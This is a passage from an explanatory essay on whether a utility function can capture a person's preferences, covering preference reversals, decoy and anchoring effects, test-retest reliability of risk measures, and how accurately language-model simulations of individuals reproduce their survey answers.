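*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) compared two ways of valuing a bet. In one, people chose many times between the bet and various certain sums, and the researchers inferred the bet's value from how often people chose it over each sum. In the other, the same people stated a value directly, under a standard procedure that rewards honest answers. Preference reversals largely disappeared with the inferred values but remained very common with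 the stated ones. People's choices were therefore mostly consistent with each other, and the inconsistency came from asking them to state a price.

To find the teaching post's utility for the simulated Clara, it would therefore be safer to offer her a series of choices between the post and various lotteries than to ask at what chance she would be indifferent. Scoring a future between 0 and 1 is a different task. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on its probabilities, as choices do, so scores might agree with choices better than prices do. But even if Clara's choices are consistent with one another, that does not show that choosing is the right way to ask. If she chooses the teaching post but would demand more money to give up the research post, whoever designs the questions has to decide which answer to trust.

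Language models can also show preference reversals of their own. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered questions about 28 pairs of gambles in 25,920 calls. The models frequently chose the safer bet but valued the riskier one more, and their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. This is one informal experiment, but if the result replicates, a simulated Clara could show a reversal that comes from the model rather than from the real Clara's preferences.

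### An option that nobody wants

Suppose another laboratory offers Clara a research post like the one she already has, but with a lower salary and a shorter contract. The new offer is clearly worse than the first research post but not clearly worse than the teaching post, since it still has the advantages of research. Clara would have no reason to take it, and by menu invariance it should not affect how she ranks the other two. If it makes her more inclined to take the first research post, it has acted as a decoy.

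Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the decoy effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). In the study, 153 students chose among products such as cars, beers and television sets, each described on two attributes. Two products competed, one better on the first attribute and the other better on the second. The researchers then added a decoy, a third product that was inferior to one of the two but not to the other. Adding the decoy tended to increase the share of students who chose the product superior to it, by several percentage points on average.

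This is awkward even for the defence that saved transitivity from Tversky's gambles. If everyone chooses from some ranking, adding an option can only take choices away from the others:

P(A chosen from A, B and D) ≤ P(A chosen from A and B).

Anyone who picks A from the larger set ranks it above B, and so would also have picked it from the smaller set. Adding an option therefore can't raise A's share, even if people's rankings change from day to day, as long as the new option doesn't affect which ranking they use.

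It is unclear how often this happens outside questionnaires. In a long series of studies reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when participants compared numbers in a table, but it largely vanished when pictures or direct experience replaced the numbers. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect occurs only when people notice at once that the decoy is inferior and don't already strongly prefer one of the main options. This is a reasonable description of when to expect the effect, but in giving it they also concede that many real choices won't meet these conditions.

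Clara knows hospitals well, so a worse research post might not influence her at all. The simulated Clara might be easier to influence, because a machine would probably give her short descriptions of futures, much like the tables in which the effect is strongest. Clara also has no preference between the two jobs, which is when a decoy can affect a choice. The designer could avoid decoys by presenting each future alone, but then the simulation would have nothing to compare it with, and people value things differently in isolation, as they did with the bets.

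### Prices from an irrelevant number

All these effects shift a preference between options. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked whether the overall level of a person's valuations might be arbitrary too. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a box of chocolates and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the highest price they would pay. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

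The students' valuations were nevertheless orderly. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Any one student's answers, viewed alone, would have seemed sensible and consistent. A simulated Clara's scores could likewise pass every consistency check even if their overall level depended on a number that came up early in the conversation.

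Later experiments suggest the effect is much weaker. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little anchoring in what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, 2012). Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, on payment for listening to unpleasant noises, and also found a weaker effect (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2014).

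Anchoring is far more robust in estimates of fact than in valuations. Klein and colleagues gave people a number that was clearly too high or too low before asking for, say, the height of Mount Everest, and found larger effects than the original research had. But these results aren't evidence that a person's valuations are arbitrary, because the height of a mountain has a correct answer that she just doesn't know. On the present evidence, an irrelevant number can sometimes change what people say they would pay, but by less than the keyboard example suggests.

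### Constructed or discovered

Psychologists and economists have drawn different conclusions from this research. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored preference to report. They construct an answer when asked, using whatever the task makes prominent, so different tasks produce different answers. Plott, who had failed to discredit the reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people do have consistent preferences but that their first answers in an unfamiliar situation reflect them poorly. With practice, incentives and feedback, he argued, people discover what they want and the anomalies fade.

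Unlike the other view, Plott's implies that answers obtained by different methods should converge with practice. James Cox and Grether looked for this in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), which compares individual decisions with decisions in markets. In the first round of their auctions, participants produced the familiar reversals. After five rounds, their bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer went mainly in one direction. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether with making reversals less common, which Grether and Plott's own changes had not done.

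Plott predicts convergence, but it can also happen because participants in a repeated auction see what others pay. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) that people's bids tended to move towards the prices they had observed. People might therefore learn from a market what a bet sells for without learning what it is worth to them, and their bids would become more orderly without revealing a preference they had from the start.

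Slovic's view also has limits. Everyone took the better pair of gambles once they could see that it was better, and Clara doesn't need to construct a preference for the teaching post with an extra $500 over the same post without it. His view seems most plausible when options have different advantages and a person has to trade one against another. These are also the comparisons where a utility function would be most useful.

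We may not need to settle this dispute for Clara's case, because even if Plott's hypothesis is right, it implies little about decisions that people make only once. Clara won't live through ten years abroad five times and revise her judgment each time. A designer could let the simulated Clara practise on thousands of imagined careers, but her verdict would then reflect a great deal of experience that the real Clara lacks.

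### Putting the context into the outcome

The best defence of a utility function is to say that the outcomes were different after all. Amartya Sen gives the classic example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest could take an apple from a basket or take nothing. If there is one apple left, he takes nothing. If there are two, he takes one. The second apple seems to have reversed his preference between an apple and nothing, which violates menu invariance. But he is merely polite. He would like an apple, and he doesn't want to be the person who took the last one. His ranking is

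an apple with another left over ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple,

and there is nothing wrong with it. Sen drew the lesson that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

He also describes how the options on a menu can give you information. You might accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but decline the same tea if he also offers cocaine, because you have learned something about him. Some context effects in experiments may be reasonable in this way, since a person who can't judge a product may take the wording or the other products as a hint about it.

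The same defence can work for the preferences in Allais's example, which no utilities seemed to fit. One might say that winning nothing is more painful for a person who has just turned down a certain million. Suppose u($1m) = 1, u($5m) = 1.2 and u(nothing) = 0, but "nothing, after refusing a certain million" has a utility of −2. The lottery in the first choice is then worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.12 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11. Both of the common preferences now maximise expected utility.

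Treating the options in each question as new outcomes does make a person's answers consistent, but it would work for any answers. Suppose Clara prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for no reason. Call the options A₁ and B₁ in the first question, B₂ and C₂ in the second, and C₃ and A₃ in the third. She then prefers A₁ to B₁, B₂ to C₂ and C₃ to A₃. This is no longer a cycle, so we can give the preferred option in each pair a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. We could do the same with lives saved and lives lost, or with any other example. The theory therefore rules out no answers, and it predicts none, because we can't infer u(A₃) from u(A₁). These utilities wouldn't help an optimiser either, since the research post that Clara actually lives through is neither A₁ nor A₃.

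John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of two, and that is a reason for a preference, so the guest's outcomes are different. Saving 200 people out of 600 and letting 400 of them die do not differ in any way that could justify a preference. People whose choice changes with the wording are therefore inconsistent, and the theory can again rule out some patterns of preference.

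Broome's rule separates outcomes in a plausible way, but it means the utility function no longer comes from Clara's preferences alone. The theory was supposed to represent her preferences as they are. Under the rule, somebody must first decide which differences between outcomes are good reasons to prefer one to another. Suppose she would be content in her present job if nobody had offered her another, but would feel like a coward in it after turning down the post abroad. If that feeling gives her a reason, keeping the job with and without the offer are two different outcomes and she has an ordinary preference; otherwise they are the same outcome and she is inconsistent. We can't tell which from her answers alone, and a designer who decides for her puts some of his own view of good reasons into the scores.

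He could ask Clara to decide which differences matter. That works when she has a firm view, as Sen's guest presumably does. But her answer is another expressed preference, which wording can influence like the others, and she might defend a difference that seems to everyone else to be no reason for a preference. Two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants defended their reversals to the end. Some economists avoid the problem by using welfare criteria that rank options only where a person's answers agree across contexts, which leaves other options unranked.

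Broome's rule leaves another difficulty with measuring such utilities. The lottery method has to offer Clara every outcome in combination with every other, and some combinations can't be offered. Nobody can offer Sen's guest a choice between the last apple and an apple with another left over, because if both are available, neither is the last. Nor can anyone give Clara a choice between keeping her job with no offer from abroad and keeping it after refusing one. A simulated Clara would still produce a number for each, but nobody could check those numbers against the real Clara's choice, because she could never face it.

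## Whether people repeat their own choices

Suppose the designer settles on one wording, one form of answer and one set of options, then asks Clara the same question about the two jobs in March and again in May. The case for using her verdict as a goal assumes that her preferences are the same both times, even if noise sometimes changes her reply. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly with gambles and small sums of money. Some report that people are very stable and others that they are hardly stable at all, partly because they define "stable" differently.

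### The person, the ranking and the average

A person's preferences are stable if she gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Psychologists more often test whether people keep the same rank within a group, so that the person who was most cautious in March is still the most cautious in May. Economists sometimes check only whether the group's average has changed.

In an invented example, four nurses on each of three wards face Clara's choice. On two occasions, each nurse states the percentage chance of getting the research post that would make the lottery exactly as good, for her, as the teaching post.

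| Ward | First answers | Second answers | Average | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50, 70, 40, 60 | 55, then 55 | 0 |
| South | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 55, 65, 75, 85 | 55, then 70 | 1 |
| East | 69, 70, 70, 71 | 70, 69, 71, 70 | 70, then 70 | 0 |

On the north ward the average doesn't move, although every nurse changes her answer by at least 10 points. On the south ward the nurses keep their order perfectly while all of them change their minds. On the east ward nobody moves by more than a point. If someone offered these nurses the lottery at a 60% chance, all four would refuse it both times, and at 80% all four would take it both times. Yet the retest correlation is zero, because they differ so little that changes of one point scramble their order. (Their average also stays put, as it must when everybody nearly repeats herself.)

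The argument about Clara holds only if people are like the nurses on the east ward. Most of the published evidence is correlations, and a low correlation could come from nurses like those on either the north ward or the east ward.

Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, asked people what exact chance of winning $100 they would find as good as a bet for $100 on which two forecasters disagreed. About nine days later, 268 of them answered again. The average answer was 44.27% the first time and 44.25% the second, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.24. Answers varied between people with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With a correlation that low, each person's answer must typically have moved by about 9 points too, so these people resemble the north ward.

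### Patience after a year

Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, ran one of the larger tests of repeated choice at a centre in Boston that helps people on low incomes with their taxes. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner. One in ten visitors received what they had chosen in one of the questions. As a group, people's choices did not differ significantly between the two years.

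The researchers also followed 203 individuals who took part in both years and made orderly choices each time. These people gave the same answer in both years to 73% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. The correlation between the two years' choices was 0.46.

Meier and Sprenger used tax records to check whether changes in people's lives, such as in income, unemployment, tax refunds or number of dependants, accounted for the reversals. These and the other characteristics they examined explained at most about 8% of the variation in how people's answers changed. Some people's preferences may have changed for reasons that tax records don't show, but much of the instability looks like noise.

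### A fixed utility function with noise

If reversals are noise, then Clara can have a fixed utility function and still contradict herself. In a random-utility model, she acts each time on u(A) plus a random disturbance and u(B) plus another. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, the chance that she chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B)))).

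This is the logit formula, which for two options is the same as Boltzmann rationality. The chance that two answers to the same question differ is 2 × P × (1 − P). With β = 5 and Clara's utilities from before, 1 for the research post, 0.7 for the teaching post and 0 for staying in her present job, she reverses herself about 30% of the time between the two new posts, 6% of the time between the teaching post and her present job, and 1% of the time between the research post and her present job.

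The model is a serious reply to the evidence of inconsistency because its predictions can be tested. People should often reverse their choices between options of similar value, and rarely reverse others. The logarithms of the odds should also add across pairs of options. Clara's log odds are 1.5 for choosing the research post over the teaching post and 3.5 for choosing the teaching post over her present job, so they should be 5 for choosing the research post over her present job. If her choices passed such tests, a designer could average out the noise by asking her many times.

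Meier and Sprenger used a version of this model, with logarithms of utility, to estimate how much instability noise alone would produce. They simulated people who had fixed preferences and answered all 22 questions twice. With the amount of noise that best fitted the real data, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.09, far below the 0.46 found in real people, probably because the model gave everyone the same preferences and so counted differences between people as noise. With less noise, closer to what earlier studies had found, the correlation rose to 0.45.

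So far this favours the fixed utility function, but the simulated people were far too erratic within a single session. Even with the smaller amount of noise, over 99% of them made contradictory choices, such as turning down $47 now in favour of $50 later and then taking $44 now. Only 14% of the real participants did so. If the noise is separate for each question and large enough to explain why people change their answers over a year, it makes people look much less consistent on any one day than they are.

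The layout of the questionnaire might explain this, because it is easy to answer consistently when the amounts are listed in order. In *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (Wölbert and Riedl, 2013), however, students at Maastricht University made three sets of nine choices between sooner and later payments, in no obvious order. In 94% of the sets, the student's answers fitted a single degree of patience. Estimates of a student's patience from different sets on the same day correlated at 0.80 or more. When 53 of the students came back five to ten weeks later, estimates from the same set correlated less strongly between the two dates, at 0.61 to 0.68.

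A person's answers seem to shift partly together from one occasion to the next. She might be short of cash that week, or decide at the start of a session to follow a rule such as never waiting more than a month. The random-utility model can allow for this by adding a disturbance that lasts all day. Asking Clara a thousand questions in one afternoon would then give the designer a very precise estimate of what she wanted that afternoon, but it wouldn't remove the day's disturbance.

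### The same question several times in a row

In experiments on repeated choice, researchers usually spread out the repetitions and don't tell participants about them. In *Un Deliberately Stochastic*, Coricelli lists John Hey and Chris Orme's 1994 experiment on gambles as an example. A participant in such a study may have forgotten her first answer.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants some questions at distant points in the session, as is usual, and others several times in a row, after telling them the questions would repeat. They wanted to distinguish whether people's choices vary because their utilities fluctuate, because they make mistakes, or because they vary their answers on purpose. If Clara's utilities drift over weeks, three answers she gives within a minute should agree. Even if she is careless, she can repeat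 what she said a moment ago.

A large majority of participants varied their answers in both conditions, and those who did so in one tended to do so in the other. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 71% gave different answers when questions were repeated in a row. That figure counts everyone who varied at least once, so the share of choices that changed could be much lower. Someone with a 20% chance of varying on each of six questions would vary on at least one of them 74% of the time. The variation occurred almost entirely in questions where neither option was clearly better, as a model with noise would also predict.

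Even so, it is odd to change an answer when one knows that the question is the same. *Deliberately Stochastic*, a theoretical paper on such choices, reads the result as people explicitly choosing to give different answers. If that is right, noise around a fixed utility function is the wrong description, because nobody who maximises expected utility has a reason to let a coin decide. With utilities of 1 and 0.7, a fair toss between Clara's two posts is worth

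0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85,

which is less than the research post for certain. If the two posts were exactly equal, the toss would be worth the same as either, and she still wouldn't prefer it.

People seem to want to randomise when offered the chance. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave participants a list of choices in which one option stayed the same and the other varied from row to row, and let them randomise in any row. Most participants randomised in most questions, over ranges of value that the abstract calls "very large". According to *Deliberately Stochastic*, Dwenger and colleagues also found that many people choose lotteries between the available options, and saw similar patterns in applications to German universities.

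A wide range of this kind looks much like a gap in someone's preferences. Clara's gap in the earlier example ran from a 50% to an 85% chance of the research post, and she might well toss a coin within it. Agranov and Ortoleva relate the desire to randomise to models of incomplete preferences. If Clara's answers vary for this reason, a designer who averages them will get a number somewhere in the middle of the gap and wrongly treat it as a measurement of her utility with the errors removed.

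The evidence for deliberate randomising is disputed, though. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations for why people choose mixtures of options. Noisy choice accounted for most of the mixtures, while incomplete preferences and a taste for mixing itself accounted for a small share. People who hear the same question three times may also suspect that the experimenter wants variety. A designer therefore can't assume that most reversals are deliberate or that all of them are errors.

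### Measures of risk-taking

Clara's choices between lotteries depend partly on her attitude to risk, and psychologists have measured attitudes to risk more often than almost any other preference. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compiled 358 measures from surveys that questioned the same people more than once. The surveys covered 579,114 respondents and yielded 74,264 retest correlations.

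To separate random error from slower change, they fitted the formula

r(t) = R × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)),

where r(t) is the correlation between two measurements t years apart. R is the reliability, the share of the variation between people that is not random error. The share c of this reliable variation depends on things that can change, and s is how much of the changeable part persists from one year to the next. If R = 0.6, c = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the correlation falls from 0.6 for an immediate retest to 0.40 after five years.

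| Kind of measure | Example | Mean reliability (95% interval) | Lowest and highest by area of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | Work 0.52, recreation 0.66 |
| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | Ethics 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Behavioural task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

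The lottery method for finding Clara's utilities is a behavioural task, so the 0.25 is worrying. It can't be due to people changing over the years, because the formula estimates that separately. But it might partly be due to small differences between people, as in the east ward. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may be so structured that they overpower these differences. Low reliability would then not mean that individuals contradict themselves. The estimate for behavioural tasks also rests on much less data, 1,674 of the correlations.

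A designer might consider using self-ratings instead, since economists seem to be wrong to suspect that they are just talk. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, asked 3,493 people in Germany to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to explain the rating. People mostly described things they had done, such as buying a home, changing career or driving. Readers who saw only these explanations could partly guess the ratings (a correlation of 0.27).

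People therefore seem to infer their attitude to risk from memories of their own behaviour. Those memories will be largely the same next year, which would help to explain why the ratings repeat well. But a rating of 7 is very little help in predicting whether Clara would take a 70% chance of the research post. Answers about smoking are also very repeatable, but Bagaïni and colleagues point out that reported frequencies can reflect opportunity and addiction as well as preference.

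### Asking more questions

Behavioural tasks can produce correlations much higher than 0.25. Besides their questions about patience, Wölbert and Riedl gave each student 20 lotteries, each with a list of 20 certain sums to compare it with. From the answers they estimated two numbers for each student. One was the exponent α in a value function xᵅ for x euros, where α below 1 means an aversion to risk. The other measured how far the student overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. The correlation between the two dates was 0.77 for α and 0.73 for the probability measure.

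Only 53 students returned, most of them probably from business and economics like the full sample, so the true correlations could easily be somewhat lower. Still, a good part of the difference from Bagaïni and colleagues' average seems to come from combining many answers. For single lotteries, the amounts of money that students found as good as the lottery correlated at only 0.36 to 0.68 between the two dates.

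If each answer has reliability R and the errors are independent, the average of k answers has reliability

k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R).

If R is 0.25, the formula predicts a retest correlation of 0.70 with seven answers and 0.90 with 27. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar in a further experiment, asking seven versions of each question instead of one. The retest correlation for matching an uncertain bet with an exact chance rose from 0.20–0.24 to 0.50–0.61, a little less than the formula predicts. For choices between two uncertain bets, it rose from 0.26 to just over 0.3, well below the predicted 0.71.

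This comparison is rough, because the experiment used new participants and its seven versions were not exact repeats, but it agrees with the results on patience. If a person's answers on one day share some of their error, asking more questions that day helps less than it would if the errors were independent. A designer would do better to question Clara on several days spread over some months, though the longer he waits, the more her preferences may change.

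### What an unreliable measure can show

Random error also weakens every correlation between a measure and anything else. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction, which we can turn round to read

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.5 will show only half of the true correlation between them.

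This matters for another of Bagaïni and colleagues' findings, that measures of risk-taking correlate only weakly with one another. The correlation averaged 0.17 across all pairs, 0.41 between two self-ratings, 0.20 between two behavioural tasks, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

On these figures, measurement error might explain why tasks disagree with each other, but not why they disagree with self-ratings. Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above 0.25, and the observed 0.20 is close to that limit. A self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 and a task could reach √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, but the observed correlation is far lower. This calculation is crude because it uses averages, and Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that error is the main reason for the low agreement. They found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation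 in how strongly pairs of measures correlated.

The Maastricht students give clearer evidence, because both their lottery choices and their self-ratings were fairly reliable. Their α correlated at 0.34 with their general willingness to take risks, at 0.27 with their willingness to take financial risks, and at 0.18 with their willingness to take career risks. For health and driving, the correlation was close to zero. Correcting for measurement error raises the career correlation only to about 0.25. So a designer who measured Clara's attitude to risk very accurately with gambles for money would still learn little about how she feels about gambling with her career.

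The same formula limits what anyone can learn by comparing a simulated individual with the original. Suppose a simulation knows exactly how much risk each of a thousand people is really willing to take, and a researcher checks it against their behaviour in a task with a reliability of 0.25. Its predictions have no error, so their reliability is 1, and the highest correlation to expect is

1 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5.

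A much worse simulation, whose true correlation with people's attitudes is 0.6, would score 0.3. A researcher who saw only the perfect simulation's score of 0.5 might wrongly conclude that it had missed most of the differences between people. This is one reason studies of simulated individuals often compare the simulation's score with how well people match their own earlier answers.

The limit holds only if the simulation's predictions are unrelated to the errors in the task. A simulation built from an interview on the same day as the test might reflect the person's mood as well as her attitudes. It could then score above 0.5 and look better than a simulation based only on what she usually wants.

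## How closely simulated individuals match the people they copy

To test whether a simulation reproduces Clara, a researcher has to give it information about her, ask it questions she has also answered, and compare the answers. He should also ask Clara twice, because some mismatches will come from her changing her own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 adults in the United States in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The first version simulated them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The current revision simulates the same participants with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic.

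### Predicting survey answers

Each participant first talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. It asked for their life story, then about work, money, health, religion and politics, and made up follow-up questions based on the conversation. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, which has followed Americans' attitudes and circumstances for half a century. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

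To simulate a participant, the researchers put information about her into the model's prompt and told the model to answer as she would. The prompt with the least information contained only a few demographic facts, such as her age, race, gender and politics. The one with the most contained the whole interview and her survey answers. The researchers always left out her answer to the question the model had to predict, and they dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something from the interview. For the remaining 150, the table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the participant.

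| Method | Agreement with the participant's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Language model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
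| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics barely helped tell people apart, doing only slightly better than giving everyone the same answer. The interview and the surveys helped a good deal. An interview much shorter than two hours might have been enough, because simulations given a random fifth of the interview still reached 67.1%.

The fine-tuned model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, did best. Fine-tuning trained it further on other participants' answers to the same questions. It also depended on rich information about each person, and reached only 62.2% when fine-tuned with demographics alone. But an optimiser would describe futures to the simulated Clara that nobody has answered questions about, so there would be no answers to train on. The 72.8% is therefore the more relevant figure for her. The decision trees, a conventional statistical method, also needed other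 people's answers, but they matched the richest simulation without reading any interviews.

Some of these questions are also easier than anything an optimiser would ask. The survey covers facts about people's lives as well as their attitudes, and the richest simulation got 81% of the facts and behaviours right, 71% of the political attitudes, and 69% of the social and moral ones. Park and colleagues estimate that participants state the answer to about one in ten questions in their interviews, and give a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. If a participant mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. A model might learn from Clara's letters where she trained, but she is unlikely to have written in them which of two futures is better for her.

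### Dividing by the retest

The first version of the study reported a higher figure, 85%, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) quote in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Park and colleagues calculated it by dividing the simulations' accuracy by how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, so it is not the share of questions that the simulations got right. They call the result normalised accuracy, and 100% means that a simulation predicts people's answers as well as they repeat them. The revision gives the raw figures in its main text and the normalised ones in its supplement.

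There is a good reason to make some allowance for people's inconsistency, but this division flatters every method, including those that know nothing about the person:

richest simulation: 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%

most common answer for everyone: 59.3 / 79.5 = 75%.

A score of 92% sounds nearly perfect until one learns that a single answer sheet, handed in for all 1,052 people, scores 75%. It seems fairer to ask how much of the distance between that answer sheet and the retest a simulation covers:

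(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%.

By this measure, the richest simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between the common answer's accuracy and the retest's, and the simulation built from demographics closes 5%. The choice of measure matters more for the older model, GPT-4o. In the revision's scoring, its simulations built from interviews were 65.6% accurate, which is 83% of the retest's accuracy but closes only 31% of the gap.

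Normalised accuracy also suggests that a simulation can't do better than 100%, which is false. Suppose someone asks Clara whether she would move abroad for a better job, and on any given day she says yes with a probability of 90%. If her answers on two days are independent, she agrees with herself with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If a person says yes 90% of the time, independently each time she is asked, two of her answers agree 82% of the time. A simulation that always says yes matches her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 90/82, or about 110%. With any number of possible answers, a simulation that always gives her most likely answer matches her at least as often as she matches herself. If she gives answer i with probability pᵢ, she agrees with herself with probability Σ pᵢ², and the simulation is right with probability max pᵢ, which is at least as large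 because Σ pᵢ² ≤ max pᵢ × Σ pᵢ = max pᵢ.

How far a simulation could score above the retest figure depends on why people change their answers. Suppose every question had two possible answers. An agreement of 79.5% could then mean that everyone gives their usual answer about 88% of the time. In that case a perfect simulation would score 88%, and the richest simulation has covered less than half of the distance to it. But it could also mean that people always give the same answer to 59% of the questions and answer the rest at random. Then nobody could predict more than 79.5% of the answers, and the figure of two thirds would be right. We can't tell from the retest alone which is closer to the truth. The 79.5% may also be too high, because participants could remember some of their first answers after two weeks.

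A simulation can predict a participant's survey answer more reliably than the participant repeats it. The survey asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay while the participant was growing up. GPT-4o simulations with the interview got this right 97% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers on the retest only about 92% of the time. The interviewer had asked nearly the same question shortly before the first survey. Park and colleagues dropped this question, among others, so it doesn't inflate the figures in the table.

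A milder version of the problem remains, because participants gave the interview and the first survey answers in the same wave of the study. If the simulation picks up a passing mood, it should match the first answers better than the second. When Park and colleagues scored the richest simulation against the second set of answers, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the accuracy of the demographics-only simulation barely changed (60.4% and 60.3%). About two of the twelve points that the rich information added therefore seem to come from something temporary, such as mood, rather than from participants' lasting views.

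### A copy that repeats itself

The researchers ran the simulations of 200 of the participants a second time with identical settings, which let them compare how often each simulation repeats its own answers with how often the person does.

| | Interview simulation, run twice | Interview and survey simulation, run twice | Participants, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, General Social Survey | 96% | 95% | 80% |
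| Same answer, personality questions | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Same choice, economic games | 89% | 87% | 53% |

A designer can't tell how stable Clara's preferences are by testing only her simulation, because it reads the same transcript each time and no weeks pass between its answers. Its repeatability depends on the model and its settings. GPT-4o simulations built from the same interviews repeated only 79% of their survey answers, slightly less than the people did. The increase in repeatability when the researchers changed models doesn't mean that the participants had become firmer in their views.

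The researchers also did 200 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 with no information about anyone. On 83% of the questions, it gave the same answer in every run, even though it had no person's preferences to reproduce.

A simulation optimized for accuracy should give more consistent answers than the person it copies. If Clara says yes on nine days out of ten, a simulation that varies its answers in the same proportion is right 82% of the time, and one that always says yes is right 90% of the time. Scoring by accuracy therefore rewards leaving out her variation. This is harmless if Clara has a settled view and sometimes misspeaks. But if she has no preference between the research post and the teaching post and chooses at random, the simulation will still pick the same one nearly every time, and repeating the question won't reveal that she has no preference.

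One remedy is to ask the model for probabilities instead of a single answer. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants and found the probabilities well calibrated, meaning that answers the model gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. They also scored how informative the probabilities were, from 0, no better than forecasting how the whole sample answered, to 1, certainty in the right answer every time. The richest simulation scored 0.28 and the one based on demographics scored 0.03.

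This is an improvement, but it gives the designer an ambiguous probability. A 70% chance that Clara would choose the research post could mean that she would choose it on seven days out of ten, or that she has a firm preference that the model can't predict with certainty. More information about her would help in the second case, but in the first there may be nothing more to learn.

### People who are too much alike

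Always giving the most likely answer also makes a group of people look more uniform than it is. On survey questions with ordered answers, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.87 times that of the participants' answers when the simulation had the most information about each person, and 0.70 times when it had only demographics. The decision trees reduced the spread by almost the same amount (0.85), so the effect isn't limited to language models.

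The simulated people were also too consistent across topics. The average absolute correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for participants, 0.38 in the richest simulation and 0.57 in the simulation based on demographics. Correlations between pairs of simulated survey answers were 1.74 times as strong as those between participants' answers, compared with 1.45 times for the decision trees. Here the language model does seem to add a distortion of its own, by making people more typical of their type than they are. If Clara is adventurous about countries but timid about money, a simulation may lose that difference, which could decide between her two posts.

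Rich information made the simulations more like the people they copied than like a generic person. The simulation built from demographics gave the same answer as a model with no information 75% of the time, but matched the participant only 61% of the time. The richest simulation matched the no-information model 64% of the time and the participant 73% of the time. When its answer differed from the no-information model's, it matched the participant's 67% of the time.

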